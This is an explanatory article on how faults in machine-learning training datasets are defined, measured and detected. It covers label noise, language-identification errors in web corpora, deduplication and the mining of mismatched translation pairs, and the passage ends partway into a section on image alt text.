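# Estimating the quality of large training datasets: noise, misaligned instances and dataset cartography

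## What counts as a fault in a training dataset?

A training dataset is the material from which a machine-learning model learns. It may hold fifty thousand photographs for an image classifier, each labelled with the object it shows, or billions of sentences from the web for a language model. Nobody can read all of a collection that size, so the people who build and use it have to estimate how much of it is faulty. To do that, they first have to decide what counts as a fault.

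### Examples, labels and predictions

A dataset is made up of examples. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines an example as one row of input values, possibly with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. For a spam filter, the input is an email and the label is "spam" or "not spam". Developers train the model on one part of the data, the training set, and hold back another, the test set, to measure how well the model does on examples not used in training. An epoch is one full pass over the training set, so a model trained for ten epochs processes every example ten times.

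Each time a classifier is given an example during training, it assigns a probability to every possible label. In Google's example, an image gets 0.85 for dog, 0.13 for cat and 0.02 for horse. The loss measures how far this prediction is from the recorded label, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label. If the recorded label is "dog", the loss is −ln 0.85, or about 0.16. If someone typed "horse" by mistake, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Such differences can help find wrong labels, but a correctly labelled, unusual photograph of a horse can also produce a loss of 3.9.

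The possible faults depend on what the dataset stores. In labelled data, the recorded answer can be wrong. In paired data, such as sentences with their translations or images with their captions, both items can be fine on their own but not match. Unlabelled text, which makes up most of what language models learn from in pretraining (their first and largest stage of training), has no recorded answer, so a fault must be a property of the text itself, and someone has to choose which properties matter. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) gives a working list in its instructions for a language model that inspects samples: good pretraining text is natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe, where "clean" means free of web-page code, duplicates and encoding errors. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) instead defines quality as a single number, Q = 1 − CR, where CR is the share of corrupted tokens (the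 words and word fragments that a language model processes). If a tenth of the tokens are corrupt, Q is 0.9, but the formula does not define what makes a token corrupt.

### The kinds of fault

A label error is a recorded label that a careful, competent judge would not give, such as "truck" on a photograph of a car.

A misaligned pair is two items stored as matching that do not match. (In AI safety, "misaligned" instead describes a system's goals.) For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues inspected web-crawled text in many languages by hand. They found the English phrase "A map of the arrondissements of Paris" paired with a Kongo sentence meaning that Paris is the capital of France. Both are real language, and software probably paired them because both mention Paris. The researchers also found text in the wrong language, such as a line of German verse about a werewolf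 stored as English. Some entries were not language at all, including a product code in place of a Tswana sentence and a row of unreadable characters in place of the Kurdish for "organic peanut butter".

Duplicates are a fault of the dataset as a whole, since each copy may be fine by itself. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word English sentence appears more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Repetition gives some material far more weight than anyone intended. It can also put the same item in both the training set and the data held back for evaluation, so that the model scores well on examples it was trained on. Lee and colleagues found this overlap for over 4% of the held-back examples in standard datasets. Images need a looser definition of a duplicate. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision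 for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2024) counts two different views of the same object as near duplicates.

An outlier is an example that does not belong in the dataset, even if its label is accurate. A photograph of a dog would be an outlier among images of handwritten digits.

### Hard examples that are not faults

Outliers are easy to confuse with atypical examples, which are correct but rare. For example, a handwritten seven with a bar through its stem is atypical in a collection where few writers add the bar, but it is still a seven, and a model that reads postcodes needs to recognise it. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes the two by probability. The process that generates the data produces an atypical example with a small but positive probability, and an outlier with probability zero. Outliers are therefore candidates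 for removal, whereas atypical examples should usually stay, and it may be worth collecting more of them. However, nobody knows the true probabilities for a real dataset. Gröger and colleagues instead call a sample off-topic if it got into the dataset by mistake. This is easier to apply, at least where someone remembers what the dataset was meant to contain.

Other examples are hard because competent people disagree about them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". A reader may reasonably hesitate over whether the bird talks or the cage does. They treat the recorded label as a measurement, in the way that survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire:

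recorded label = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true label of item j, and the other terms are errors. The term βⱼ is the difficulty of the item. The term ρᵢ represents the steady tendencies of annotator i, the person who assigns the label; someone without medical knowledge may reject the same true claim about vitamin D every time it comes up. The term σᵢⱼₜ is a slip on one occasion t, as when a tired annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as false after earlier marking it true. These errors need different remedies, since training the annotators will not help with a sentence that has two readings. The equation also assumes that a true label μⱼ exists. For judgements such as whether a post is hateful, Chew and colleagues let the true label vary from one annotator to another.

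*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates errors from legitimate differences of opinion by asking annotators to review the reasons for their labels. The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the reasons, without names, and judged whether each made sense, including their own. A label counted as an error if no annotator who had given it still accepted a reason for it. One item paired the statement that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the statement that it can cost as much as $5. An annotator who had answered "contradiction" later rejected that answer, presumably after reading two others' point that the text gives only a lower limit.

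Of the 878 distinct labels that the items received, 129 (about 15%) failed this test. The remaining labels averaged 1.5 per item, so many items still had more than one answer. These figures do not carry over to ordinary datasets, because the 500 items came from a pool that earlier researchers had chosen for its low agreement. But *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due to plain error. Counting every disagreement in these collections as a fault would overstate the number of errors at least fourfold.

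### Three models of label noise

The noise rate ε of a dataset is the share of its examples that have a specified fault. Two datasets with the same rate of label errors can still behave very differently, depending on which wrong labels occur and where. Researchers describe the pattern of label errors with a noise model, which gives the probability that an example whose true class is i, out of K classes, has the recorded label j.

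Under uniform noise (also called symmetric), every wrong label is equally likely:

P(recorded = j | true = i) = ε / (K − 1) for j ≠ i, and 1 − ε for j = i

With ten classes and a noise rate of 18%, a truck has a 2% chance of being labelled a frog and the same chance of being labelled an automobile. Seedat and colleagues leave the noise rate ε out of the formula and write 1/(K − 1), which is best read as the probability of each wrong label once an error has happened.

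Asymmetric or class-dependent noise gives each pair of classes a rate of its own:

P(recorded = j | true = i) = pᵢⱼ

The rates form a K-by-K table, the noise transition matrix, in which each row sums to one. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) bases its method for finding label errors on this model, arguing that people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. The model assumes that every photograph of a leopard has the same chance of being mislabeled, whatever it looks like.

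Instance-dependent noise drops that assumption and lets the rate vary with the example x:

P(recorded = j | true = i, input = x) = pᵢⱼ(x)

When label noise depends on the individual example, a sharp side view of a truck is less likely to be mislabelled than a blurred one from behind. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that no single matrix can describe such noise, because each example has its own probabilities of receiving each label. This makes the noise awkward to work with. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, found that most algorithms up to then dealt only with noise that doesn't depend on the individual example.

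Human labelling mistakes seem to depend on the individual image as well as its class. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes, with three workers to each image. Measured against the original labels, a single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote cut this to 9%. Workers confused trucks and automobiles far more often than any other pair, and statistical tests showed that the chance of a mistake also varied between images of the same class.

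All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images, and at least one of them was wrong on 40.21%. So all three chose the same wrong label for roughly 0.5% of the images, or about 240. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a label is correct, but not proof. In some of those 240 cases, though, the workers may have been right and the original label wrong.

Researchers usually test a method for finding errors by planting wrong labels in a clean dataset, so that they know where the errors are. According to Seedat and colleagues, most have planted uniform errors. In their own benchmark of thirteen methods, these were much easier to detect than instance-dependent errors. A good result on planted uniform errors therefore probably overstates how well a method works.

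### Precision, recall and AUC

Suppose a model has estimated label probabilities for ten photographs, three of which are mislabelled. The table lists the photographs from most to least suspect, starting with the one whose recorded label the model gave the lowest probability.

| Rank | Probability of the recorded label | Is the label wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | yes |
| 2 | 0.05 | no |
| 3 | 0.11 | yes |
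| 4 | 0.30 | no |
| 5 | 0.45 | yes |
| 6 | 0.62 | no |
| 7 | 0.74 | no |
| 8 | 0.85 | no |
| 9 | 0.93 | no |
| 10 | 0.98 | no |

A curator who flags everything below 0.40 gets four photographs, two of which are mislabelled. Precision, the share of flagged examples that are faulty, is 2/4, or 50%. Recall, the share of faulty examples that the curator flagged, is 2/3, or 67%. With a stricter cut-off of 0.04, precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 33%.

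The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) requires no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty example ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. The table contains 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the faulty example ranks as more suspicious in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.86. A random order would give 0.5 on average.

AUC does not depend on how rare the faults are. If the dataset held ten copies of each sound photograph, the AUC would still be 0.86, but the cut-off at 0.40 would now catch 20 sound photographs along with the 2 faulty ones, and precision would drop to 9%. In one test on X-ray images, Gröger and colleagues searched for near duplicates and reached an AUC of 98.5% but an average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 0.4%. Duplicates are a tiny fraction of all possible pairs of images, so false alarms can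 far outnumber them even when the ranking is excellent.

### What "quality" means

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a survey of work on large language models, finds no agreed definition of data quality. Most authors mean correctness, which can be checked example by example. The formula Q = 1 − CR uses this definition.

Other definitions of quality also cover the make-up of the whole dataset, including how varied it is, how much of it repeats, and which languages and groups it represents. Wu treats correctness and diversity as independent. For example, a collection of encyclopedia articles can be nearly free of errors and still contain only one style of writing. Improving correctness can also reduce diversity, because strict error filters tend to remove rare dialects and specialist subjects along with the errors.

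Quality can also mean fitness for a purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces this view to a 1996 study by Wang and Strong, who asked data users what quality meant to them and sorted the answers into fifteen dimensions, including accuracy, relevance, timeliness and ease of understanding. On this view, the same file may be good for one task and useless for another. The encyclopedia articles, for example, would be useful for training a model to answer factual questions but not for training one to follow casual conversation.

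People switch between these meanings without saying so. In the list from *Data Darwinism Part II*, "accurate" refers to correctness, "diverse in style" refers to the composition of the dataset, and "informative" makes sense only for a particular use.

### Ways of estimating it

The most direct method is to read a sample. Kreutzer and colleagues took 100 random lines for each language in each dataset and sorted them by type of fault. This took under two minutes for clean English and up to two hours for a language the reader did not know. A sample gives an estimate of how much of the data is correct, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the sample's size. If 10 lines in 100 are faulty, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 17%. The sample also doesn't show which lines in the rest of the data are faulty.

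Scoring every example with a model can help locate faults. Northcutt and colleagues use the probability that a model assigns to the recorded label, and treat a low value as a sign of error. Data maps track the same probability across training epochs. People can then check the most suspicious examples first, which Gröger and colleagues estimate reduces inspection effort by a factor of 5 to 50. However, the score measures how difficult an example is for the model, and atypical and ambiguous examples are also difficult.

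The remaining method is to train a model on the data and see how well it performs. This tests fitness for a purpose, and Kreutzer and colleagues observe that developers of web-crawled datasets mostly judge quality this way and seldom measure it directly. The result holds for the task they tried but provides little information about the parts of the data that the task does not use. CCAligned, a collection of translated web text, covers 137 languages, but its makers tested the extracted sentences by training translation systems for just six of them, all European.

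## Why does data collected from the web contain so many faults?

Software builds most large text datasets, including CCAligned. A crawler downloads web pages, and a chain of programs then extracts the text, sorts it by language, and removes copies and apparent junk. People design these programs but read very little of the output, so a mistake at one step often survives to the end. Some steps also add mistakes.

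Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe a current pipeline of this kind in *FineWeb2* and apply it to over a thousand languages. The pipeline produced 20 terabytes of text, about 5 billion documents, in 1,868 combinations of language and script. English is missing because an earlier dataset, FineWeb, covers it.

### Crawling and text extraction

The raw material comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes snapshots of the web. Penedo and colleagues used 96 of them, dating from 2013 to 2024. A page that stayed online for years can turn up in dozens of snapshots, so the crawl contains many duplicates. It also contains spam. The only check at this stage is a blocklist of web addresses meant to keep out adult sites, and unlisted ones can still get through.

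A program called trafilatura then pulls the text out of each page's code. Extraction programs can leave in menus, cookie notices and scraps of code. They can also decode characters using the wrong encoding, which turns an accented letter into a string of symbols.

Such damage can survive later cleaning. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliWeb v1*, examined the Somali part of HPLT v2, a multilingual web dataset that its makers had already cleaned. About 17.3% of the documents were copies of others, differing at most in capitals and spacing. After Dahir removed these copies and the shortest texts, a tool that repairs garbled characters changed 56.1% of the remaining documents. This figure includes documents where the tool fixed only a single apostrophe, so the share that was hard to read may be much smaller.

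### Language identification and the base rate

The next program, the language identifier, gives each document a language label and a confidence score. It has to be fast, so most pipelines use identifiers based on n-grams, short runs of characters such as "ess". If the identifier has no label for a language, the pipeline either drops pages in that language or labels them as another language. Penedo and colleagues chose GlotLID, which covers 1,880 languages, over an older identifier that covers 176. GlotLID also has labels for several kinds of noise, such as badly converted PDFs, which might otherwise be labelled as a real language.

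Rare languages are difficult even for an identifier that seldom makes mistakes. Suppose a crawl yields one billion sentences, of which 10,000 are in a rare language. The identifier has a recall of 95% for that language and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which means that it wrongly assigns one in a thousand of all other sentences to the language. The resulting corpus contains:

correct sentences = 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500

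wrong sentences = 0.001 × 999,990,000 ≈ 1,000,000

precision = 9,500 / 1,009,490 ≈ 0.9%

On a test set with equal numbers of sentences in and out of the language, the same identifier would have a precision of 99.9%. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the general formula:

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

Here x is the language's share of the web text, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. When x is tiny, the share of the corpus that is correct depends almost entirely on f. Even perfect recall would leave less than 1% of the corpus correct in the example. For 90% of it to be correct, f would have to fall to about one in a million, roughly a thousandth of its value there.

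Caswell and colleagues at Google ran into this problem while trying to collect text in a thousand languages. They ran a 224-language identifier over about 100 billion documents. Its median F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 96.8% on clean test data. They discarded any sentence whose label differed from the most common label in its document. Then they asked people who spoke each language, or a close relative of it, to judge samples in 17 languages. The median precision was 5.5%, and individual languages ranged from 0% for Guinea-Bissau Creole to 98.8% for Divehi, which has its own script.

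The formula uses one average false-positive rate, but the actual errors were clustered, and each language's corpus contained its own type of junk. Half of the Oromo corpus consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because "essa" is among the most frequent n-grams in Oromo. About 91% of the Varhadi corpus was text from badly converted PDFs. The extraction errors led to language errors because the identifier had to give the garbled characters some label, which happened to be Varhadi. A large share of the web's junk can be assigned to a small language in this way.

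Language identifiers also confuse closely related languages. Nigerian Pidgin resembles English so much that some formal sentences are identical in both. Most of the Uyghur corpus was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because the identifier had been trained on those two languages only in Cyrillic.

The team tried several remedies, but none worked for every language. One kept a sentence only if at least 20% of its words appeared in a word list for the language. This raised precision for Oromo from 5% to 78%, but precision for Bhojpuri fell from 4% to 3%. A larger neural identifier reached 83% for Bhojpuri but only 33% for Oromo. Its median over the 17 languages was 71.2%, the best of the methods they compared.

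FineWeb2 had the same problem five years later. Penedo and colleagues estimated how many documents were in the wrong language by counting those that contained none of the language's distinctive words. The estimate was above 10% for roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, and over 90% for some small languages related to a large one. In the languages above 10%, they removed most of the documents without distinctive words, keeping those whose web address pointed to the language. People then checked three languages and found that precision had risen by almost 30% in some of them.

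### How well current identifiers work on web text

Most tests of language identifiers use clean text, such as professional translations. For *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), more than eighty annotators, mostly volunteers from language-technology research, labelled the language of text from web pages. The test set has 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties, and the researchers used it to compare eight widely used identifiers.

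The table gives each identifier's F1 as a macro-average, which counts every language equally however many lines it has. The average leaves out languages that the identifier does not cover. FLORES+ is a set of professionally translated sentences.

| Identifier | F1 on FLORES+ (languages) | F1 on CommonLID (languages) |
|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 (105) | 79.3 (68) |
| fastText | 92.2 (182) | 72.6 (74) |
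| GlotLID | 96.5 (204) | 68.6 (96) |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 (193) | 68.0 (76) |
| CLD3 | 71.5 (78) | 66.2 (55) |
| pyFranc | 80.4 (160) | 61.3 (70) |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 (165) | 57.8 (86) |
| AfroLID | 67.9 (49) | 43.5 (23) |

Every language identifier scored lower on web text than on the translated sentences. GlotLID, which FineWeb2 uses, had the best score on the translated sentences but scored 28 points lower on web text. The choice of languages may explain part of the drop, because the two test sets cover different languages and CommonLID includes many that are poorly covered in other datasets.

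Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also pooled all their test sets and compared seven of the identifiers on the 76 languages that all seven cover. GlotLID came first, with an F1 of 91.6 and an average false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same rate as in the worked example. Over 1,351 languages its average rate was only 0.006%, and much of the difference arises because the mistakes are spread over more languages. Even at 0.006%, the corpus in the example would be only about 14% correct.

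The CommonLID scores are probably too favourable. Searching random web pages for rare languages is impractical, so the annotators worked on documents that existing identifiers had selected and never saw text that all of those identifiers had missed. The researchers then tested some of the same identifiers. They also dropped very short lines and lines without real language, such as bare web addresses, which removed much of the kind of junk that filled the corpora of Caswell and colleagues.

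General-purpose language models did not solve the problem either. On a smaller sample, GPT-5, the strongest of the four OpenAI models tested, had an F1 of 91.8 on the 76 common languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5. Over 1,351 languages, GPT-5 scored 70.3 and GlotLID 90.0. Newer models may do better, but running one over billions of documents would take far more compute than counting n-grams.

### Removing duplicates

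Exact copies are easy to find. For near copies, FineWeb2 uses MinHash, a method that compares short fingerprints instead of whole documents. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and computes 14 groups of eight numbers from them. Two documents count as near copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group. Let s be the number of five-word sequences that occur in both documents, divided by the number that occur in either. The chance of a match is then:

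P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

A match is almost certain at s = 0.9, but the chance falls to 56% at s = 0.7 and 5% at s = 0.5. A spammer who generates thousands of pages from one template can therefore avoid matches by varying enough of the wording.

Removing duplicates can also raise the share of junk. Many worthless pages exist in only one copy, so deduplication keeps them all while removing copies of more useful pages. FineWeb2's French data fit this explanation, in that the later filters rejected an above-average share of the pages that had no copies. They also rejected an above-average share of the most heavily copied pages, and the smallest share of pages with a moderate number of copies. Penedo and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the languages they checked. They therefore deliberately repeat some of these pages up to ten times when training a model.

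### Heuristic filters and machine-generated pages

Heuristic filters are simple rules for spotting poor text. FineWeb2's rules are based on how often words repeat and how many lines end in punctuation, among other things. Each document must also contain at least two stopwords, which are very common words in a language, such as "the" in English.

The right cut-offs differ between languages. Words are short in Chinese and long in German, so a limit on average word length that suits one would be wrong for the other. Penedo and colleagues calculated the cut-offs from reference text in each language. For one group of rules, they set each cut-off so that it would remove 10% of the language's Wikipedia. Good text that looks unlike an encyclopedia, such as song lyrics or a chat, may fail these rules. The reference text can also be faulty. Some Wikipedias contained so much English that English words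 appeared in the automatically generated stopword lists. If the team had not corrected for this, the filter could have let through English pages that the language identifier had mislabelled.

All these rules test the form of a text, and machine-generated pages often have good form. Their sentences end in full stops, their words have normal lengths, and software can make every page different. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, examined a large group of machine-generated spam pages in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, all of which had passed every step. The pages had an average language score of 0.98 and no near copies. The researchers then applied stricter limits on language score and duplication, and required three other identifiers to also label the text as Slovak. Of the spam pages, 86.6% still passed, compared with 52.0% of all other pages, so tightening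 these filters would have increased the share of spam in the corpus.

### Why failures in small languages stay hidden

Penedo and colleagues chose most of FineWeb2's settings by training small models on different versions of the data and comparing their benchmark scores. They did this in nine languages, including Chinese, French and Arabic. Swahili and Telugu had the fewest resources of the nine. They then tested the finished pipeline on five other languages with many speakers, including German and Japanese. In 11 of the 14 languages, FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual datasets. They did not test the remaining 1,850 or so combinations of language and script this way, mostly because those lack benchmarks or enough text to train a model.

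The experiments also showed how badly a setting can transfer. Models for Russian and Arabic did best when the pipeline kept only documents with a language score above about 0.8. For Swahili the best cut-off was around 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the data. The makers of mC4, an earlier dataset, had used 0.7 for every language. FineWeb2 instead sets a cut-off for each language from its own scores:

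cut-off = median score − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

This gave a value in the best range for seven of the nine test languages, but not for Chinese or Hindi. Nobody knows how often it misses that range for languages that weren't tested.

Noise rates for a whole dataset reveal almost nothing about small languages. In FineWeb2, 642 of the language-script combinations have 100 documents or fewer. Together they make up at most 0.0013% of the dataset, so even if all their documents were in the wrong language, the overall noise rate would barely change. Problems in medium-sized languages can also go unnoticed. Šuppa and colleagues point out that the extra filter for distinctive words did not apply to Slovak, despite its close similarity to Czech, because the filter was only for languages with measured contamination above 10%.

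A small corpus may be of limited use even when its text is in the right language. In 70% of FineWeb2's language-script combinations, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Little else exists online in many of these languages. The language identifier adds to the imbalance because its clean training text for many of them was mostly the Bible, and it recognises similar text best. An audit that checked only the language would miss this imbalance.

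Datasets of translated sentences inherit all these faults, and matching the sentences adds more.

### Where wrong labels come from

The cheapest way to label an example from the web is often to use the search query that found it. *CleanNet* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced Food-101N, a dataset of 310,000 pictures collected by searching Google, Bing, Yelp and TripAdvisor for 101 dishes. Each picture is labelled with the dish in the query, but a search for a dish may also return a picture of the menu or of a different dish on the same table. The team checked about 60,000 labels by hand and estimated that 80% of the labels in the dataset were right. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) later used 52,867 of the checked pictures and reported that 18.4% of them had a wrong label.

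The checkers recorded only whether each label fitted, so nobody knows what the mislabelled pictures show. Some may show none of the 101 dishes, so no label in the dataset would fit them. Other web datasets are worse. Lee, He and their colleagues report an estimate that only about 62% of labels are correct in Clothing1M, a dataset of a million pictures of clothes in 14 categories.

Paying people to label images avoids the search engine's mistakes but introduces human ones. The terms of work for CIFAR-10N, the relabelled version of CIFAR-10, rewarded speed more than care. Wei and colleagues paid workers 3 cents per ten images, with a large bonus for those who completed more than the average number of batches. They did not use the known labels to accept or reject work, and turned away only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern.

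In CIFAR-10N, a single worker's answer was wrong for about 18% of the images (17.2% in the best of the three sets of answers), and a majority vote was wrong for 9.0%. The dataset also has a "worst" version, which uses a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one, so 40.2% of its labels are wrong. This version is meant as a hard test for methods that cope with noise, and its error rate does not measure how often a typical worker was wrong.

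If the workers had made their mistakes independently, the majority vote would have been wrong for at most 8.3% of the images, and at least one worker would have been wrong on about 44%. The actual figures were 9.0% and 40.2%, so the workers tended to make mistakes on the same images. Voting therefore removes fewer errors than it would if the mistakes were independent.

The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, which must explain some of the mistakes. But in a separate project, CIFAR-10H, about 51 people labelled each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. When Li and colleagues picked one of these labels at random for each image, only 5.1% were wrong. The two projects used different images from the same dataset, so who did the work and how it was organised probably explain much of the gap between 5% and 17%.

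The number of classes also matters. When Wei and colleagues had workers choose among 100 classes for images of the same size, 40.2% of individual answers differed from the original label. Some of those images fit more than one class, so not every difference was a mistake.

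## How do mismatched pairs arise, and how are they detected?

Some translated text comes already paired, such as the documents that the European Parliament and the United Nations publish in several languages. These texts are formal and mostly political, so developers who want other subjects or languages turn to the web, where nobody has recorded which sentences translate each other or whether the text near a picture describes it. Software has to infer the pairs, and most misaligned pairs result from its errors.

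### Matching pages by address

Many websites put a language code in each page's address, so the addresses of a page's English and Chinese versions may differ only in having "en-gb" or "zh-cn". El-Kishky, Chaudhary and colleagues (2019), in *CCAligned*, used these codes to pair pages from 68 snapshots of Common Crawl. They paired two pages if their addresses were identical after deleting the codes, and kept the pair only if a language identifier confirmed that each page was in the language its code indicated. This produced 392 million pairs of pages.

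Twelve speakers of the languages checked 180 of these pairs, 30 in each of six languages, by opening both pages side by side. By majority vote, 84.4% of the pairs matched. In about 40% of the failures, a page had changed since the crawl or now redirected elsewhere, and in another 20%, one page was a shortened translation of the other. After a second round of judging for these cases, the figure rose to 94.5%. In some of the remaining failures, the main text of both pages was in the same language and only the menus and titles were translated.

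The samples were small, so a result of 27 good pairs out of 30, as in Arabic and Estonian, is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 97%. The figure also applies to whole pages, and software still has to match the sentences within them. Kreutzer and colleagues later found a much lower share of correct pairs among the extracted sentences. One possible cause is that El-Kishky and colleagues kept the longest version of each page from all the snapshots, so the two pages in a pair can date from different years.

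### Mining with sentence embeddings

Sentence mining compares the sentences themselves and ignores addresses. A model called an encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers train the encoder on known translations so that sentences with the same meaning get similar embeddings in any language. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For each sentence, the program finds the closest one in the other language and keeps the pair if their similarity is above a threshold.

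A fixed threshold on cosine similarity works badly because some sentences are close to many others on their topic. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, give the example of a French sentence that lists tea, rice, camphor and silk among a country's farm products. Its closest English sentence, with a similarity of 0.818, lists wheat, potatoes and cotton. Another French sentence has a correct translation at only 0.737, so any threshold that keeps the correct pair also keeps the wrong one. But the farming sentence has three more neighbours at 0.808 or above, while the other sentence's next-best match is at 0.499.

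Artetxe and Schwenk therefore divide the similarity of a pair by the average similarity of each side to its nearest neighbours:

margin(x, y) = cos(x, y) / [(A(x) + A(y)) / 2]

Here A(x) is the average cosine similarity between sentence x and its k nearest neighbours in the other language, with k set to 4, and A(y) is the same for y. A pair with a similarity of 0.85 among neighbours averaging 0.80 scores 0.85 / 0.80 = 1.06. A pair with a similarity of 0.75 among neighbours averaging 0.55 scores 0.75 / 0.55 = 1.36, so it ranks higher despite its lower raw similarity. For the two French sentences, counting only the neighbours on the French side, the wrong pair scores about 1.00 and the correct one about 1.33.

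The margin raised precision from 78.9% to 95.2% and recall from 75.1% to 94.4% for English and German on a standard test. Only 2–3% of the sentences in the test have a translation.

The margin can also reject good pairs. If the text contains several paraphrases of the right translation, they raise the neighbours' average and lower the score. Text in the wrong language has the same effect. *WikiMatrix* (Schwenk, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a French sentence about a very big house and its perfect German translation. If the supposedly German text also contains the sentence in English, Hungarian and Indonesian, all four are about equally close to the French, and the margin is near 1. Mistakes in language identification can therefore remove correct pairs from a dataset as well as add wrong ones.

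Schwenk and colleagues used the margin to extract 135 million sentence pairs from Wikipedia, in 1,620 combinations of languages. They chose the threshold by training translation systems on four combinations of European languages. The best values for those four ranged from about 1.03 to 1.05, and they used 1.04 for every combination. The first pair in the worked example has a margin of 1.06, so it would be kept.

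### Sentences alike in form that state different facts

Wikipedia articles on the same subject in two languages are called comparable because their content is similar, though often neither is a translation of the other. The French article may have a sentence about when a church was built, while the English article has only a similar sentence about when it was restored. Most of the content of the two sentences is the same, so their embeddings are close and the program pairs them.

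Searching only within the matching article probably makes this worse. An article has a few hundred sentences, and few of them resemble any given candidate, so the neighbours' average is low and the margin is high. Schwenk and colleagues expected such a search to return many sentences of the type "NAME was born on DATE in CITY". They searched the whole of Wikipedia instead, where thousands of similar birth sentences raise the average and bring the margin closer to 1. A wider search also includes more wrong candidates, and Schwenk and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

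How well an encoder separates near copies affects the quality of the pairs it mines. In the usual test, the encoder matches about 1,000 sentences with their translations, which many encoders do without error because the sentences have little in common. *xSIM++* (Chen, Heffernan and colleagues, 2023) makes the test harder by adding about 43,000 altered English sentences. In one, a tennis player wins 98% of net points instead of 88%, and in others a name changes or "good" becomes "bad".

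They then mined text for ten languages with few resources, using eleven versions of the encoder for each, and trained a translation system on each set of mined text. For pairs of encoders in the same language, the harder test correctly predicted which would lead to better translations 72% of the time, and the usual test 35%. The usual test probably did worse than guessing because it often gave both encoders the same score, which counted as a miss.

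Newer encoders learn from such near copies directly. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes an encoder for more than 1,500 languages. During part of its training, the developers add sentences that differ slightly from the true translation in wording or grammar, and train the encoder to move their embeddings away from that of the original sentence.

Simple rules catch cruder mismatches. *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026), which extracts sentence pairs in rare languages from old documents, drops a pair if one sentence is more than twice as long as the other or if the two are almost identical. *MERIT* (2026) also compares the share of digits and punctuation on each side. Neither set of rules would detect 98% written in place of 88%, since both numbers have two digits.

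### One threshold does not fit all languages

A pair can also match and still be a bad translation. Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) tested matching and translation quality separately in *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*. For matching, they compared four encoders on 6,654 translation directions (English to Zulu and Zulu to English count as two). Harrier had the best average but came first in only 3,047 directions, while Jina-v3 had the worst average but came first in 1,540. They recommend choosing both the encoder and the threshold for each direction.

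In one test, nine automatic evaluators of translation quality scored professional translations. A good evaluator was expected to score them close to 1, but the highest average was 0.62. Bicleaner, a tool for cleaning translated text, averaged 0.21, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have discarded more than half of the translations. Evaluators tended to give higher scores when they officially supported the target language. Using the same cut-off for every language can therefore remove good text from the languages that have the least of it.

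General-purpose language models can also judge whether pairs match. *UPRPRC* (2025) used three to check paired paragraphs from United Nations documents, and counted a document as good only if all its sampled pairs passed. This rule is strict, because with ten sampled pairs and a 2% chance of failure for each, about 18% of documents would fail.

For the rarest languages, mining now supplies very little training data. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) lists about 100,000 mined sentences in some 60 languages, compared with about 135 million sentences from back-translation in over 2,000 languages. Back-translation pairs a text with a model's translation of it, so the two sides should match, but the translation can be poor, and the model sometimes repeats itself or copies the source.

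### Why web text often does not describe the image

Software that collects image-text pairs usually matches each image with its alt text, which web developers add for search engines and for people who cannot see the image. Developers don't have to describe what the image shows. A shop may enter a product code, and a travel site may write "Book now" for a photograph of a beach. A newspaper caption may name the politicians at a meeting without mentioning anything else in view.

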